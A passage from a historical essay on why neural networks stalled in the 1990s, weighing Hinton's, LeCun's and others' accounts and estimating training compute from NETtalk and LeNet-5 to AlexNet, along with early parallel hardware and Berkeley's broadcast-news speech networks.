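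By then the Bell Labs project had ended for different reasons. Mitchell interviewed LeCun about them in 2026 for *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field. When AT&T broke up in 1996, LeCun and the other researchers stayed with AT&T, while the engineers who had turned their character readers into products went to a new company, Lucent. NCR, which sold the cheque-reading machines, also became a separate company and received the patents on convolutional networks. According to LeCun, nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun became a department head, decided that his department would not work on neural networks because interest had shifted, and spent about five years on compressing scanned documents for the internet. He took up neural networks again in 2002.

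One of the strongest groups in the field therefore stopped for six years, although its methods worked and its computers were getting faster. A shortage of computing power played no part in the break-up. But the break-up explains only why the work stopped at AT&T. Researchers elsewhere could have continued, but most chose not to.

### Hinton's explanations

Hinton has explained the decline many times, and his explanations differ. In the 2012 lecture, he said that most people had blamed backpropagation itself for failing to make good use of several hidden layers. He thought they were largely wrong and called the obstacle "a practical limitation not a theoretical one." He said computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. The networks had also been too small, and their starting weights so small that the error signal died away on its way back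 through the layers.

Hinton's conclusion leaves out one of the causes he lists, badly chosen starting weights. These were a fault of method, and researchers could have corrected them without faster computers. His full list therefore fits the necessity reading, while his conclusion is closer to the sufficiency reading.

Gao's *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of university lecture slides, attributes a second version to Hinton. It lists four causes: computers were millions of times too slow, labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, researchers set the starting weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong type of non-linearity (the curve that each unit applies to its total). Gao gives no date or occasion for the list, so it is weaker evidence of Hinton's views than the lecture. But if Hinton did give this list, two of his four causes were by then faults of method.

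The numbers also imply networks of quite different sizes. Training compute grows roughly with the number of examples times the size of the network. If datasets should have been hundreds of times larger and computers thousands of times faster, the extra speed would have allowed networks about ten times larger. With the figures in Gao's list, they could have been about a thousand times larger. Hinton may have had later and bigger systems in mind for the second version. In both versions, the factor measures how far the 1990s fell short of some later success. The necessity reading depends on the smallest amount of compute with which a network could have beaten its rivals, which Hinton did not estimate.

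In the abstract of a talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton did not mention computers and wrote that deep networks had fallen out of favour because labelled data were scarce and the weights were difficult to optimize. He recommended pretraining each layer on unlabelled data to solve both problems. At the time he, LeCun and Bengio all believed that deep networks needed pretraining. LeCun told Mitchell that this proved wrong, since rectified linear units, proper normalization and a few other tricks made it unnecessary. Hinton's explanation matched the remedy he was working on, which is a reason to be careful with the later explanations as well.

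In his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton gave more credit to hardware. He listed pretraining, dropout and rectified linear units as technical advances, but said the main reason for success was plenty of labelled data and convenient computing power, and called the increase in computing power "the deciding factor". He dated the technical advances to between 2005 and 2009, although dropout did not appear in print until 2012. The error suggests he was speaking from memory, but it doesn't affect his argument much.

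Hinton made his strongest statement when Mitchell interviewed him for *Machine Learning*. He said that in 1986 he and his colleagues believed they had solved everything, and that they had, without knowing it, because they lacked only data and compute. He called better units and better ways of limiting overfitting "little problems". This is very nearly the sufficiency reading, with data added. But he also said that researchers had to invent transformers to make the approach "really efficient", and Gundlach and colleagues' comparison showed that this one change can substitute for a great deal of hardware. Whether the other improvements were minor depends on how much compute they saved, and Hinton gave no figures.

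Hinton told Mitchell that during the long wait for more data and compute, he and other researchers had not realized that the lack of these was the main problem. He had said in 2014, as quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, that he, LeCun and Bengio "all knew" that neural networks would be the answer. Both can be true, since a person can trust a method without knowing what it lacks. But he had not always trusted backpropagation. Shortly before the 1986 book that made the method famous went to press, he withdrew as one of its main authors because he considered backpropagation a silly idea and thought that Boltzmann machines, another kind of neural network, were the future.

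### LeCun, Bengio and the part played by fashion

LeCun gave Mitchell a different explanation. He thought researchers had left neural networks for SVMs and Bayesian networks (models that represent how probabilities depend on one another) because they preferred methods with tidy theory. Neural networks worked very well, he said, and "the performance was there". He thought it was a mistake to ignore a method that works better because the available theory does not cover it.

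He was right that neural networks performed well at character recognition, where convolutional networks were about as good as the best SVMs and were in commercial use. They did not perform as well on most other tasks. Hinton recalled in 2012 that plain networks with several hidden layers, and recurrent networks, had been a disappointment, and in 2014 that rival methods had done as well as neural networks or better on many problems. In 1998, a researcher who worked on anything except small images could have chosen an SVM based on its results alone.

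The evidence for the influence of fashion is better in later years, when it clearly affected how people judged good results. In 2011 LeCun and colleagues submitted a paper to CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the object it belonged to. According to LeCun, the network matched or beat the best results of the time and ran 50 times faster than its closest rival, but all three reviews were very negative. They had trained it on only a couple of thousand images. Hinton said in his Turing lecture that one reviewer had complained that the paper revealed nothing about vision because the network had learned everything. A machine-learning conference later accepted the work. However, the machines of 2011 were far faster than those of 1998, so the episode cannot show that an earlier network would have produced good results.

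In a 2014 interview summarized in KDnuggets' *Talking Machine*, Bengio said he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they were afraid that conferences would reject their papers, as often happened. Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun saw that a convolutional network could win the ImageNet contest, but all the students and postdocs he asked to try it declined. Moravec had compared research to a lottery in which progress depends on having enough tickets, and very few people were working on neural networks in these years. If the computers of the time could have supported the later improvements to neural networks, a shortage of researchers could have delayed those improvements by years, and the discovery reading would be wrong that hardware caused the delay.

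But fashion may have depended on hardware. Hinton said that nobody could be convinced while computers were slow, because a network that read digits did not impress researchers who worked on real photographs. Critics had also predicted that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve although much better ones exist elsewhere. In Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, LeCun said that bad local minima turned out to be rare, and that a network just big enough for its task could get stuck but larger ones were easier to train. If so, researchers limited to small networks would have run into the problem the critics predicted, and had good reason to believe them.

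This is the best support for the discovery reading in any of the participants' accounts, because it describes how a lack of compute could have let a mistaken belief persist. But it leaves a gap. The network's size matters only relative to its task, so a researcher in 1995 could have run the experiment on a workstation by using a very easy task and a network that was large for it. The result might not have persuaded anybody that the same would happen with photographs.

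### Witnesses with less at stake

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio know the history better than almost anyone, but they are also the people who turned out to be right, and they shared the Turing Award for this work. Researchers who waited just as patiently for faster machines to make some other method work, and never saw it happen, are not asked to explain why. Each man's explanation also suits his own record. Hinton's view that networks lacked only data and compute implies that the method he helped make famous in 1986 was essentially complete. LeCun blames fashion, which implies that his networks of the 1990s were already good enough.

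The same caution applies to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led another of the few groups that kept working on neural networks. He has long maintained that the main ideas of deep learning date from the last century and that ever cheaper computing made them practical. One section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) is titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", although in the next he warns readers not to neglect theory. He is perhaps the participant closest to the sufficiency reading. He also published many of the older ideas himself, and they look more important if they lacked only hardware.

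Patrick Winston's testimony is useful because he had nothing to gain from claiming that neural networks had been sound all along. He ran MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 1997, and the lab was known for symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, he said that neural networks had produced no impressive results "until computers grew up", and that computing power remained the most important enabler of deep learning. He undervalued the networks that read cheques, but his account fits the necessity reading, since he did not say that faster computers were enough.

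Outside scholars also mention computing power, but always together with data. *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, groups backpropagation with the statistical language methods of the same period, since both relied on large amounts of computing and training data. IBM's speech-recognition group used such statistical methods without neural networks. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech with the same general approach.

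This is a fairly good example of what Moravec described, a method that worked in principle and became practical on faster machines. But researchers in every branch of machine learning had slow computers by later standards, so slow computers can explain why they left neural networks only if those networks needed more computing power, or more data, than rival methods before they became worth using. Hinton suggested something like this in 2012. He said that SVMs suit problems with few inputs and a lot of noise, whereas images and speech have so much structure that programs do better when they learn their own features, which takes a lot of computation.

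In *Neurons spike back*, the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) used citations to study the same decades. They collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, and compared how many works from each tradition researchers cited over time. They describe a long conflict in which supporters of symbolic AI mocked and ostracized those working on neural networks, until researchers used massive data and greater computing power to revive the idea of machines that learn from examples. That conflict helps explain the 1970s and 1980s more than the late 1990s, when neural networks lost ground mainly to other methods that learned from data. The citation counts cannot measure that loss because the search terms for the two collections did not include SVMs.

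Simard and colleagues may have given the most valuable testimony, because they wrote in 2003 and could not have been fitting their account to the success of neural networks in 2012. Simard was hardly neutral, since he had worked on neural networks at Bell Labs. He and his colleagues wrote that people avoided neural networks because training them seemed to require "arcane black magic". They suspected that some of the special techniques of the 1990s had been ways of coping with slow computers, and they had tried leaving several of them out.

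Simard and colleagues' plain network had a single layer of 800 hidden units. Trained without deformed images, it misread 1.6% of the MNIST test digits, about a third as many as the similar network of 1998. They offered two possible reasons for improvements of this kind. Computers had become about 30 times faster in eight years, so they could make hundreds of passes through the training set, and they had used a different loss function that made the network learn faster. Both changes allowed more training in the available time, which suggests that the plain networks of the 1990s could have learned much more with further training. When the team added elastically deformed images, the error fell to 0.7%, and a convolutional network trained on such images reached 0.4%, the best result they knew of. They concluded that the size and quality of the training set mattered most.

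## Training compute from NETtalk to AlexNet

Hinton has variously said that the computers of the 1980s and 1990s were thousands or millions of times too slow. Estimates of training compute give a rough check on both figures. Few papers from the time reported how much arithmetic their experiments took, but they usually described their networks in enough detail to work it out.

### How to estimate training compute

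The usual method is to count operations. Each connection takes one multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition, so two FLOP) in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the error signal and one for the gradient of the weight. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through them

The formula, a rule of thumb given in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, ignores the computation needed to update the weights. Updating them adds about a third in a plain network that does so after every example, but very little in a convolutional network, which has far fewer weights than connections.

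The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the 1989 zip code network in 2022, counted about 64,000 multiply-adds per image. Training made 23 passes through 7,291 images, or 167,693 presentations. Each multiply-add is two operations, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training took 64,000 × 2 × 3 × 167,693, or about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. The Sun workstation ran for three days, or 259,200 seconds, so it averaged about 0.25 million FLOP per second.

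The other method multiplies the training time by the rated speed of the hardware and by the fraction of that speed the program achieved. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both methods to AlexNet. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the network for five to six days on two graphics processors, each rated at 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. If the program achieved a third of that speed, the run took 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI got 4.7 × 10^17 by counting operations (0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, 1.2 million images, 90 passes). The agreement is partly luck, since the one-third is a guess and OpenAI warned that estimates based on training time can easily be off by a factor of two.

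Neither method includes the trial runs before the final one. Authors rarely report these runs, so the published figures understate the total compute by an unknown amount.

### The estimates for six networks

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute. The table compares its figures with direct counts based on the networks' sizes and training runs. The last column is a rough judgement of how far off the better of the two figures could be.

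| Network | Year | Hardware | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) | Direct count (FLOP) | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 1987 | VAX 11/780 minicomputer | 2.8 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 2 times |
| Zip code network | 1989 | Sun-4/260 workstation | 1.5 × 10^12 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 2 times (direct count) |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | IBM workstation | 1.8 × 10^13 | none | 10 times or more |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | One 200 MHz processor | 2.8 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 2 times |
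| 2010 digit network | 2010 | Graphics processor | not listed | 3.5 × 10^15 | 3 times |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Two graphics processors | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 2 times |

The training compute count for Cireşan and colleagues' 2010 digit network uses about 12 million weights and about 800 passes through the 60,000 MNIST images. These figures come from cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, a guide to rebuilding the network. TD-Gammon's compute is harder to count because the network had to evaluate many possible moves at every turn as well as learn from the one it chose, and because Tesauro trained several versions of different sizes.

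Epoch AI's figure for the zip code network is almost certainly wrong. It is 23 times the direct count, and the network was trained for 23 passes through the training data, so somebody probably multiplied by the number of passes twice. The database also gives a lower figure, 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, for the Bell Labs group's next network, which had about 50% more connections. The error hides most of the growth of the 1990s. LeNet-5 took 39 times as much compute as the zip code network by the direct counts, but only about twice as much by Epoch AI's figures.

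Errors of this size are not surprising in such old material. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says the group grades its entries as probably correct to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude for systems before 2012.

### AlexNet compared with the 1989 network

AlexNet took about seven million times as much training compute as the zip code network. Most of the increase came from the larger network and images, which required about 11,700 times as many multiply-adds per image. AlexNet also had 165 times as many training images and made about four times as many passes through them.

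Part of the growth in training compute therefore reflects growth in labelled data. A researcher in 1989 with a computer seven million times faster, but still only 7,291 labelled digits, would have struggled to make good use of the extra speed, since the network already read nearly all of those digits correctly.

Hinton was talking about the speed of computers, which is slightly different from total compute. AlexNet's two processors together averaged about a trillion FLOP per second, four million times as fast as the Sun workstation. (The rest of the seven-million-fold increase in compute came from training for nearly twice as long.) This speedup fits the "millions" that Gao's slides attribute to Hinton. The "thousands" in Hinton's 2012 lecture is too low for AlexNet, whose processors were nearly 90,000 times as fast as even LeNet-5's, which averaged about 11 million FLOP per second. But "thousands"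 is about right for the 2010 digit network, which took 1,400 times as much compute as LeNet-5.

Hinton may therefore have been right both times, since he was talking about different successes. AlexNet also won by a wide margin, so a smaller network trained with less compute might still have won.

### The trend before and after 2010

A comparison of two networks depends heavily on which two are chosen. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) instead fitted a trend to many systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. From 19 systems from before 2010, they estimated that training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled about every six months. OpenAI had found a similar change in the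 trend, with compute doubling about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months from then until 2018.

The later rate is well supported, since it rests on about a hundred systems. The earlier rate is much less certain because it rests on only nineteen systems over 58 years, about one every three years, and training compute varies enormously even within a single year. Epoch AI's current list includes two neural networks from 1960, a perceptron with 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP and ADALINE with 6.6 × 10^3, which is about 100,000 times less. A trend line that starts near ADALINE will be far steeper than one that starts near the perceptron.

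Moravec wrote that the power available to AI programs hardly changed between 1960 and 1990, but a doubling every 21.3 months would have increased training compute more than 100,000-fold over those years. The zip code network, however, took only about 90 times as much compute as the 1960 perceptron, which is much closer to the stagnation he described, especially if some of the increase came from longer training runs. Nineteen systems are too few to settle whether he was right.

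The interval of 17 to 29 months allows for some of this, because Sevilla and colleagues recalculated the trend 1,000 times with resampled data, multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two. It doesn't allow for a mistake as large as 23-fold or for a biased choice of systems.

The choice of systems is the bigger problem. To be included, a system had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Researchers cite LeNet-5 today partly because its descendants succeeded. An experiment that used a lot of compute but failed is unlikely to be on the list. Most commercial systems are probably missing too, because their makers published little.

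Epoch AI's list now includes two language models that Google published in June 2007, which took 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Both took more compute than AlexNet did five years later. They worked from counts of how often short sequences of words occur in text, and were not neural networks. The trend line of Sevilla and colleagues reaches only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP by 2010, thousands of times less than either model took. According to the list, a neural language model from Bengio's group in Montreal took 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP in 2000, more than the digit network of 2010. The famous systems of the period are therefore a poor guide to how much compute anyone could have used.

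Training compute grew increasingly fast across the networks in this history, roughly as the trend suggests. It doubled about every 20 months from the zip code network to LeNet-5, every 13 or 14 months from LeNet-5 to the 2010 digit network, and every three or four months from there to AlexNet. But Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump that would show when the change happened, and their result was almost the same whether they placed it in 2010 or 2012.

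Neither trend dips in the late 1990s, when most researchers gave up on neural networks. OpenAI said that AI's booms and busts had little effect on the compute used for training. If compute kept growing at its usual pace, a new shortage cannot explain why interest fell then, though people might have lost patience with an old one.

### Cheaper hardware, longer training and larger budgets

Training compute can grow because a dollar buys more speed, because researchers train for longer, or because they spend more. Between 1989 and 2012, nearly all of the growth came from getting faster hardware for the same money. Training time rose only from three days to five or six. Spending on hardware probably fell. Moravec estimated that a workstation cost $10,000 in the late 1980s, while the graphics processors that trained AlexNet sold for about $500 each, plus the cost of an ordinary computer.

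This is close to what Moravec expected in 1998. Spending per machine fell a little further than he thought it could, but the price of computing fell so much faster that the drop in spending made no difference.

The pattern changed after 2012. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Its study of graphics processors released from 2006 to 2021 found that, for those typically used in machine-learning research, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. The remaining growth, roughly threefold a year, came from larger budgets and longer training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes most of the growth to larger machines, which now contain more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

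### Could an earlier supercomputer have trained AlexNet?

Hanson had asked Moravec whether AI depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anyone. The two give very different dates for when AlexNet could have been trained. The table divides AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by the speed of the fastest supercomputers of three earlier years. The speeds come from Linpack, a standard test in which a machine solves a large set of equations. Training a network usually uses a machine less efficiently, so the last column assumes 17% of the Linpack speed, the fraction OpenAI uses for ordinary processors.

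| Year | Machine | Linpack speed (FLOP per second) | Time at full speed | Time at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | NEC SX-3 | about 2 × 10^10 | 9 months | 4.4 years |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | about 1.3 × 10^12 | 4 days | 25 days |
| 2005 | Blue Gene/L | about 2.8 × 10^14 | 28 minutes | 3 hours |

The 2005 times are too short. Blue Gene/L had 131,072 processors, and AlexNet changed its weights after every 128 images, so about a thousand processors would have had to share the work on each image and exchange results constantly. But even if training had taken a hundred times as long as estimated, it would have finished in under two weeks.

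So enough computing power to train AlexNet existed by 1997, fifteen years before anyone did it. But ASCI Red cost around $50 million, and the US government had built it at Sandia National Laboratories to simulate nuclear weapons. The purchase price alone, spread over five years, comes to about $800,000 a month. Blue Gene/L also belonged to a weapons laboratory. No group working on neural networks could have expected to get a month on either machine to try a method that most of the field had abandoned.

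They would also have needed the machine for more than a month, because nobody designs a network like AlexNet correctly at the first attempt. Fifty runs of 25 days each would have occupied the whole of ASCI Red for more than three years. This is the strongest support for the discovery reading in the compute figures, because a machine barely fast enough for the final run is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know what that run should be.

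The processor that trained LeNet-5 would have needed about 1,300 years to train AlexNet. For ordinary laboratories of the 1990s, this is strong evidence for the necessity reading, as long as the method is AlexNet's. By 2019, researchers had found methods that reduced the computation needed 44-fold. These would have cut the time on the LeNet-5 processor to about 30 years and the time on the 1990 supercomputer from 4.4 years to about five weeks. A 1990 machine was therefore fast enough for someone who had the methods of 2019 and 1.2 million labelled photographs, but several of those methods came from experiments that no machine of 1990 could have run in a reasonable time.

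By 2007 a company like Google had access to this much compute, and Google had already used more on its language models. A university group with a few ordinary computers still didn't have enough until graphics processors became fast enough and easy enough to program.

### Rising compute and the cause of success

Training compute rose for decades before neural networks succeeded, but that doesn't prove it caused the success. Disk space, the number of images on the internet and the number of people trained in machine learning rose over the same period, and a chart of any of them would look similar. The compute figures also depend on the amount of data, because the formula for training compute multiplies by the number of training examples.

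After 2012, companies bought larger machines because neural networks had started to work. The steep growth in training compute in those years is therefore partly a result of that success, and it isn't evidence of what held the field back in the 1990s.

Rival methods could run on the same hardware. Sevilla and colleagues note that researchers were training support vector machines on graphics processors by 2008, four years before AlexNet. If faster hardware had been enough, support vector machines should have improved as dramatically as neural networks did. They didn't, which suggests that neural networks could turn extra compute into accuracy in a way that their rivals could not. That would be an advantage of the method itself, even if nobody could see it until the hardware was cheap.

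## Researchers who had faster machines at the time

A few groups in the 1980s and 1990s trained neural networks on machines hundreds or thousands of times faster than a workstation. If a lack of computing power was the main thing holding neural networks back, these groups should have gotten clearly better results than everyone else. Their results are also relevant to Hanson's question about the median and the largest computer.

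### What researchers thought they needed

In late 1987 the US defence research agency, DARPA, commissioned a survey of the field, which it published as the *DARPA Neural Network Study* (DARPA, 1989). Its panels rated each computer by how many connections it could store and how many it could process per second. They estimated that the machines of the day could process roughly ten million connections per second, and a fly a billion. They concluded that hardware was limiting important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness."

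Their own survey of applications does not fit this conclusion well. Researchers had described 77 applications to the panels, and existing machines could easily run the ones the panels reviewed. Only four were in practical use, all on personal computers. One of the more promising networks learned to tell a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor from 104 sonar echoes, and a faster computer could not have got much more out of so little data.

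The panels said this was because researchers had no funding and had chosen projects to suit cheap computers. That is plausible, but the panel on simulation tools included employees of HNC and TRW, two companies that built computers for neural networks. DARPA also admitted that too little was known about how training time would grow on large, real-world problems.

Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, made a rough estimate of that growth. Suppose a network has N weights. The time for one forward and backward pass grows in proportion to N. A larger network can also absorb more training examples, so their number grows with N too. Hinton had observed that the number of times the weights must change grows roughly with N as well. Multiplying the three gives

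learning time ∝ N × N × N = N³

on an ordinary computer, or N² on a parallel machine with a processor for every connection. On the first estimate, a computer a thousand times faster could train a network only ten times larger. Hinton called backpropagation inadequate "in its current form" for larger tasks, and he expected more from dividing networks into modules than from improving the use of gradients. This is quite different from his later recollection that only data and compute were missing.

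The estimate was far too pessimistic. AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many weights as the 1989 zip code network, so by the N³ rule it should have needed about 200 billion times as much compute. It needed seven million times as much, because the number of training images and the number of passes through them increased far less than the number of weights. But nobody could have known this in 1989, and anyone who believed the N³ rule had little reason to think faster machines would be enough.

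Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had analysed the limits of single-layer networks in 1969, argued in the 1988 edition of their book *Perceptrons* that success on small problems is no evidence that a method will cope with large ones. The symmetry network of 1986 illustrates the difficulty. Its weights for the three pairs of inputs were in the ratio 1:2:4, so mismatches in different pairs could never cancel out. The same kind of solution for 32 pairs would need a largest weight two billion times the smallest, and faster machines would not make such weights much easier to learn.

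### The fast machines

Builders of fast machines usually tested them on NETtalk, the pronunciation network, in a version with 60 hidden units and 13,826 connections. They measured speed in connections updated per second, where one update includes both the forward and the backward pass. Most of the figures in the table come from a comparison in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989).

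| Machine | Connections updated per second | Compared with the Sun workstation |
|---|---|---|
| VAX 11/780 minicomputer | 27,000 | 0.8 |
| Sun 3/160 workstation | 34,000 | 1 |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 million | 53 |
| Connection Machine CM-1, 16,000 processors | 2.6 million | 76 |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 million | 200 |
| Warp | 17 million | 500 |
| Connection Machine CM-2, 64,000 processors | 40 million | 1,200 |
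| IBM GF11 | 901 million | 26,500 |

Carnegie Mellon developed Warp, a machine with ten processors that General Electric sold for about $350,000. In *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (1988), Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues first gave each processor a tenth of the network. They then found it faster to have nine processors each run the entire network on different training examples while the tenth added up the weight changes.

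They used this speed in a Carnegie Mellon project that was trying to make a van drive itself. Pomerleau trained a network to find the road in images from a camera and a laser rangefinder. The network had 105,084 connections, and its training involved 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated road images. This took about 3.5 hours on Warp and would have taken about ten weeks on the Sun, so hardly anyone would have trained it more than once without a fast machine.

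In the early 1990s, however, Pomerleau replaced the large driving network with one of only a few thousand connections, which learned to steer in minutes from examples of a person driving. Training a small network on real examples from the road ahead worked better than training a large one on simulated examples.

The GF11 was much faster still. IBM had built it with 566 processors for calculations in particle physics. Witbrock and Zagha got the chance to program it for neural networks, and they wanted to use it for speech recognition. A typical training run for recognizing spoken digits had taken a week on a Convex C-1 and would have taken about 20 minutes on the GF11. They thought a machine several orders of magnitude faster than the Convex "might permit a worthy attack" on general English.

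In August 1989 only 356 of the processors worked well enough to use. The hardware made so many errors during development that the program had to replace implausibly large weight changes with zero. Each processor also needed its own copy of the network, which limited networks to about 170,000 weights. Witbrock and Zagha described how to adapt the program for speech, but they reported only speeds.

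Witbrock and Zagha's speed figure also overstates how fast the GF11 could learn. The machine got its speed by running hundreds of examples at once, and in the test it changed the weights only once per pass through 12,022 examples. NETtalk learns best with frequent changes. A version that changed the weights after each example had learned the task in ten passes. At one change per pass, ten passes would have allowed only ten changes, which could hardly have been enough. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that changing the weights after every 512 examples would have cut the speed to about 180 million connections per second. They thought the GF11 might conceivably take longer to learn NETtalk than one of the slower machines.

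In a report whose title means *Speeding up the backpropagation algorithm for speech neural networks*, Haffner, Waibel and colleagues (1988) at ATR in Japan described how they trained a network to distinguish the sounds b, d and g in under a minute on an Alliant parallel computer. With 5,000 examples and an hour of training, it recognized all the Japanese consonants with 96.7% accuracy. Part of the speed came from changes to the learning rule, such as larger steps and more frequent weight changes, rather than from the faster computer.

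Bell Labs designed chips for neural networks, and its abstract *Neural Network Chips* (1988) states that the networks' effectiveness depends largely on efficient parallel hardware. But the analog chip that Säckinger and colleagues built there in 1991 ran networks that ordinary computers had already trained, so it sped up reading but not training, which was the slow part.

At the speeds in the table, Warp could have done the arithmetic for training Bell Labs' 1989 zip code network in about eleven minutes instead of three days. The finished network would have been hardly any better, but the team could have tried hundreds of designs in the time it took to train one. This is the kind of benefit the discovery reading describes.

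### Why the Connection Machines stood idle

The Connection Machine, which Hanson had raised as an objection to Moravec, had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Blelloch and Rosenberg (1987), in *Network learning on the connection machine*, programmed the machine's first model to run backpropagation. Their program could simulate networks with up to 16 million connections, at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2. They gave each connection its own processor. NETtalk had fewer than 16,000 connections, so three quarters of a full-sized machine would have been idle. Communication between the processors was the main limit on speed.

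In his reply to Hanson, Moravec explained why the second model, the CM-2, got very little use in AI laboratories. A handful of these labs had received machines with 4,096 processors. During a sabbatical at the manufacturer in 1992, he tried about half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto one of these machines. The program repeatedly had to line up two grids, and the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same work more cheaply and with far less trouble. He said other users had the same experience. The next model would have been more useful, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars.

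Backpropagation suited the CM-2 much better than Moravec's program did. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues measured about 2.5 million weight updates per second on a 4,096-processor machine, over 70 times the speed of the Sun. They calculated the 40 million in the table from this result. But they worked for the machine's manufacturer, and they had to rethink the algorithm to get that speed. Their demonstration network, trained on 64 images, learned to clean up noisy images of letters and other characters.

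Moravec's account therefore explains part of what happened. The machines were awkward to program, and ordinary computers usually caught up within about five years. But researchers who overcame these problems mostly ran small tasks faster, so their results are little evidence of what large networks could have learned. They would have needed a large labelled dataset as well as a fast machine to find that out.

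### Speech recognition in Berkeley

In 1991 researchers in Berkeley asked whether networks with several million weights would be useful, and decided that no computer they could buy was fast enough to find out. UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) describes the machines they built instead. They designed their own processor, the T0, and put it on a board called SPERT that fitted into an ordinary workstation. They made more than 50 of these systems, and each speech researcher in the project had one. Four boards could train a network of 5 million weights at over a billion connections per second, roughly 500 times the speed of the processor that trained LeNet-5.

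The designers had learned from earlier special-purpose hardware that speech recognizers spend much of their time on work other than running the network, such as searching for the most likely sequence of words. If the network takes 80% of the time, even an infinitely fast neural-network chip makes the whole program only five times faster. They therefore built a fairly general processor with extra instructions for neural networks, which was also easier to program.

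Dan Ellis and Nelson Morgan, of the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, then ran the experiment that the earlier groups had not, training networks of increasing size on increasing amounts of recorded television and radio news (*Size matters*, 1999). Each was a plain network with a single hidden layer. It took in nine successive short slices of sound and estimated which of 54 speech sounds the middle slice contained. A separate program turned these estimates into words.

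The researchers searched over networks of 500 to 4,000 hidden units and training sets of 9.25 to 74 hours, then went one step beyond that range. *Broadcast News* (Ellis, 1998) gave the results for the three largest steps. The word error rate is the number of words wrong, missing or wrongly inserted, as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate |
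|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

The largest network had about 2.4 million weights, assuming that it too took in nine slices at a time, and its training set contained 32 million slices. By the usual formula, a single pass took about 5 × 10^14 operations, nearly 200 times as many as the entire training of LeNet-5, which was trained the same year. The processor that trained LeNet-5 would have needed more than a year for each pass.

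This is the best evidence from the period that more compute could have improved neural networks without any change of method. Ellis and Morgan were surprised that such a simple system worked so well. The last step may look slightly better than it should, because the group also improved the training labels that identified the sound in each slice. An earlier round of relabelling, with no change in size, had lowered the error from 39.4% to 38.6%.

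Ellis and Morgan also found that, for a given training time, the best results came with about 25 training slices per weight. A group with a much faster computer but the same recordings would soon have fallen below that ratio as it enlarged its network, and would have gained less from each increase in size.

The system improved steadily but was still not competitive. Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, listed the results of that year's official evaluation, which had two test sets. The Berkeley network was part of a joint European and American entry called SPRACH, which had error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% and came seventh of nine on both sets. IBM's entry had error rates of 14.5% and 12.4%. The leading groups used statistical models without neural networks and had put much of their effort into adapting them to individual speakers. This adaptation may explain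 part of the gap, so the comparison does not prove that the network was the weak point, but it does show that three weeks on special hardware could not make up for the other groups' advantages.

Adding a network of a different design also helped about as much as using a larger network. In one test, a recurrent network from Cambridge had an error rate of 29.9% and the 8,000-unit network had 29.7%, but combining them reduced the rate to 25.4%. That gain of 4.3 points is slightly larger than the gain from the last doubling.

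### Why nobody extrapolated the 1999 curve

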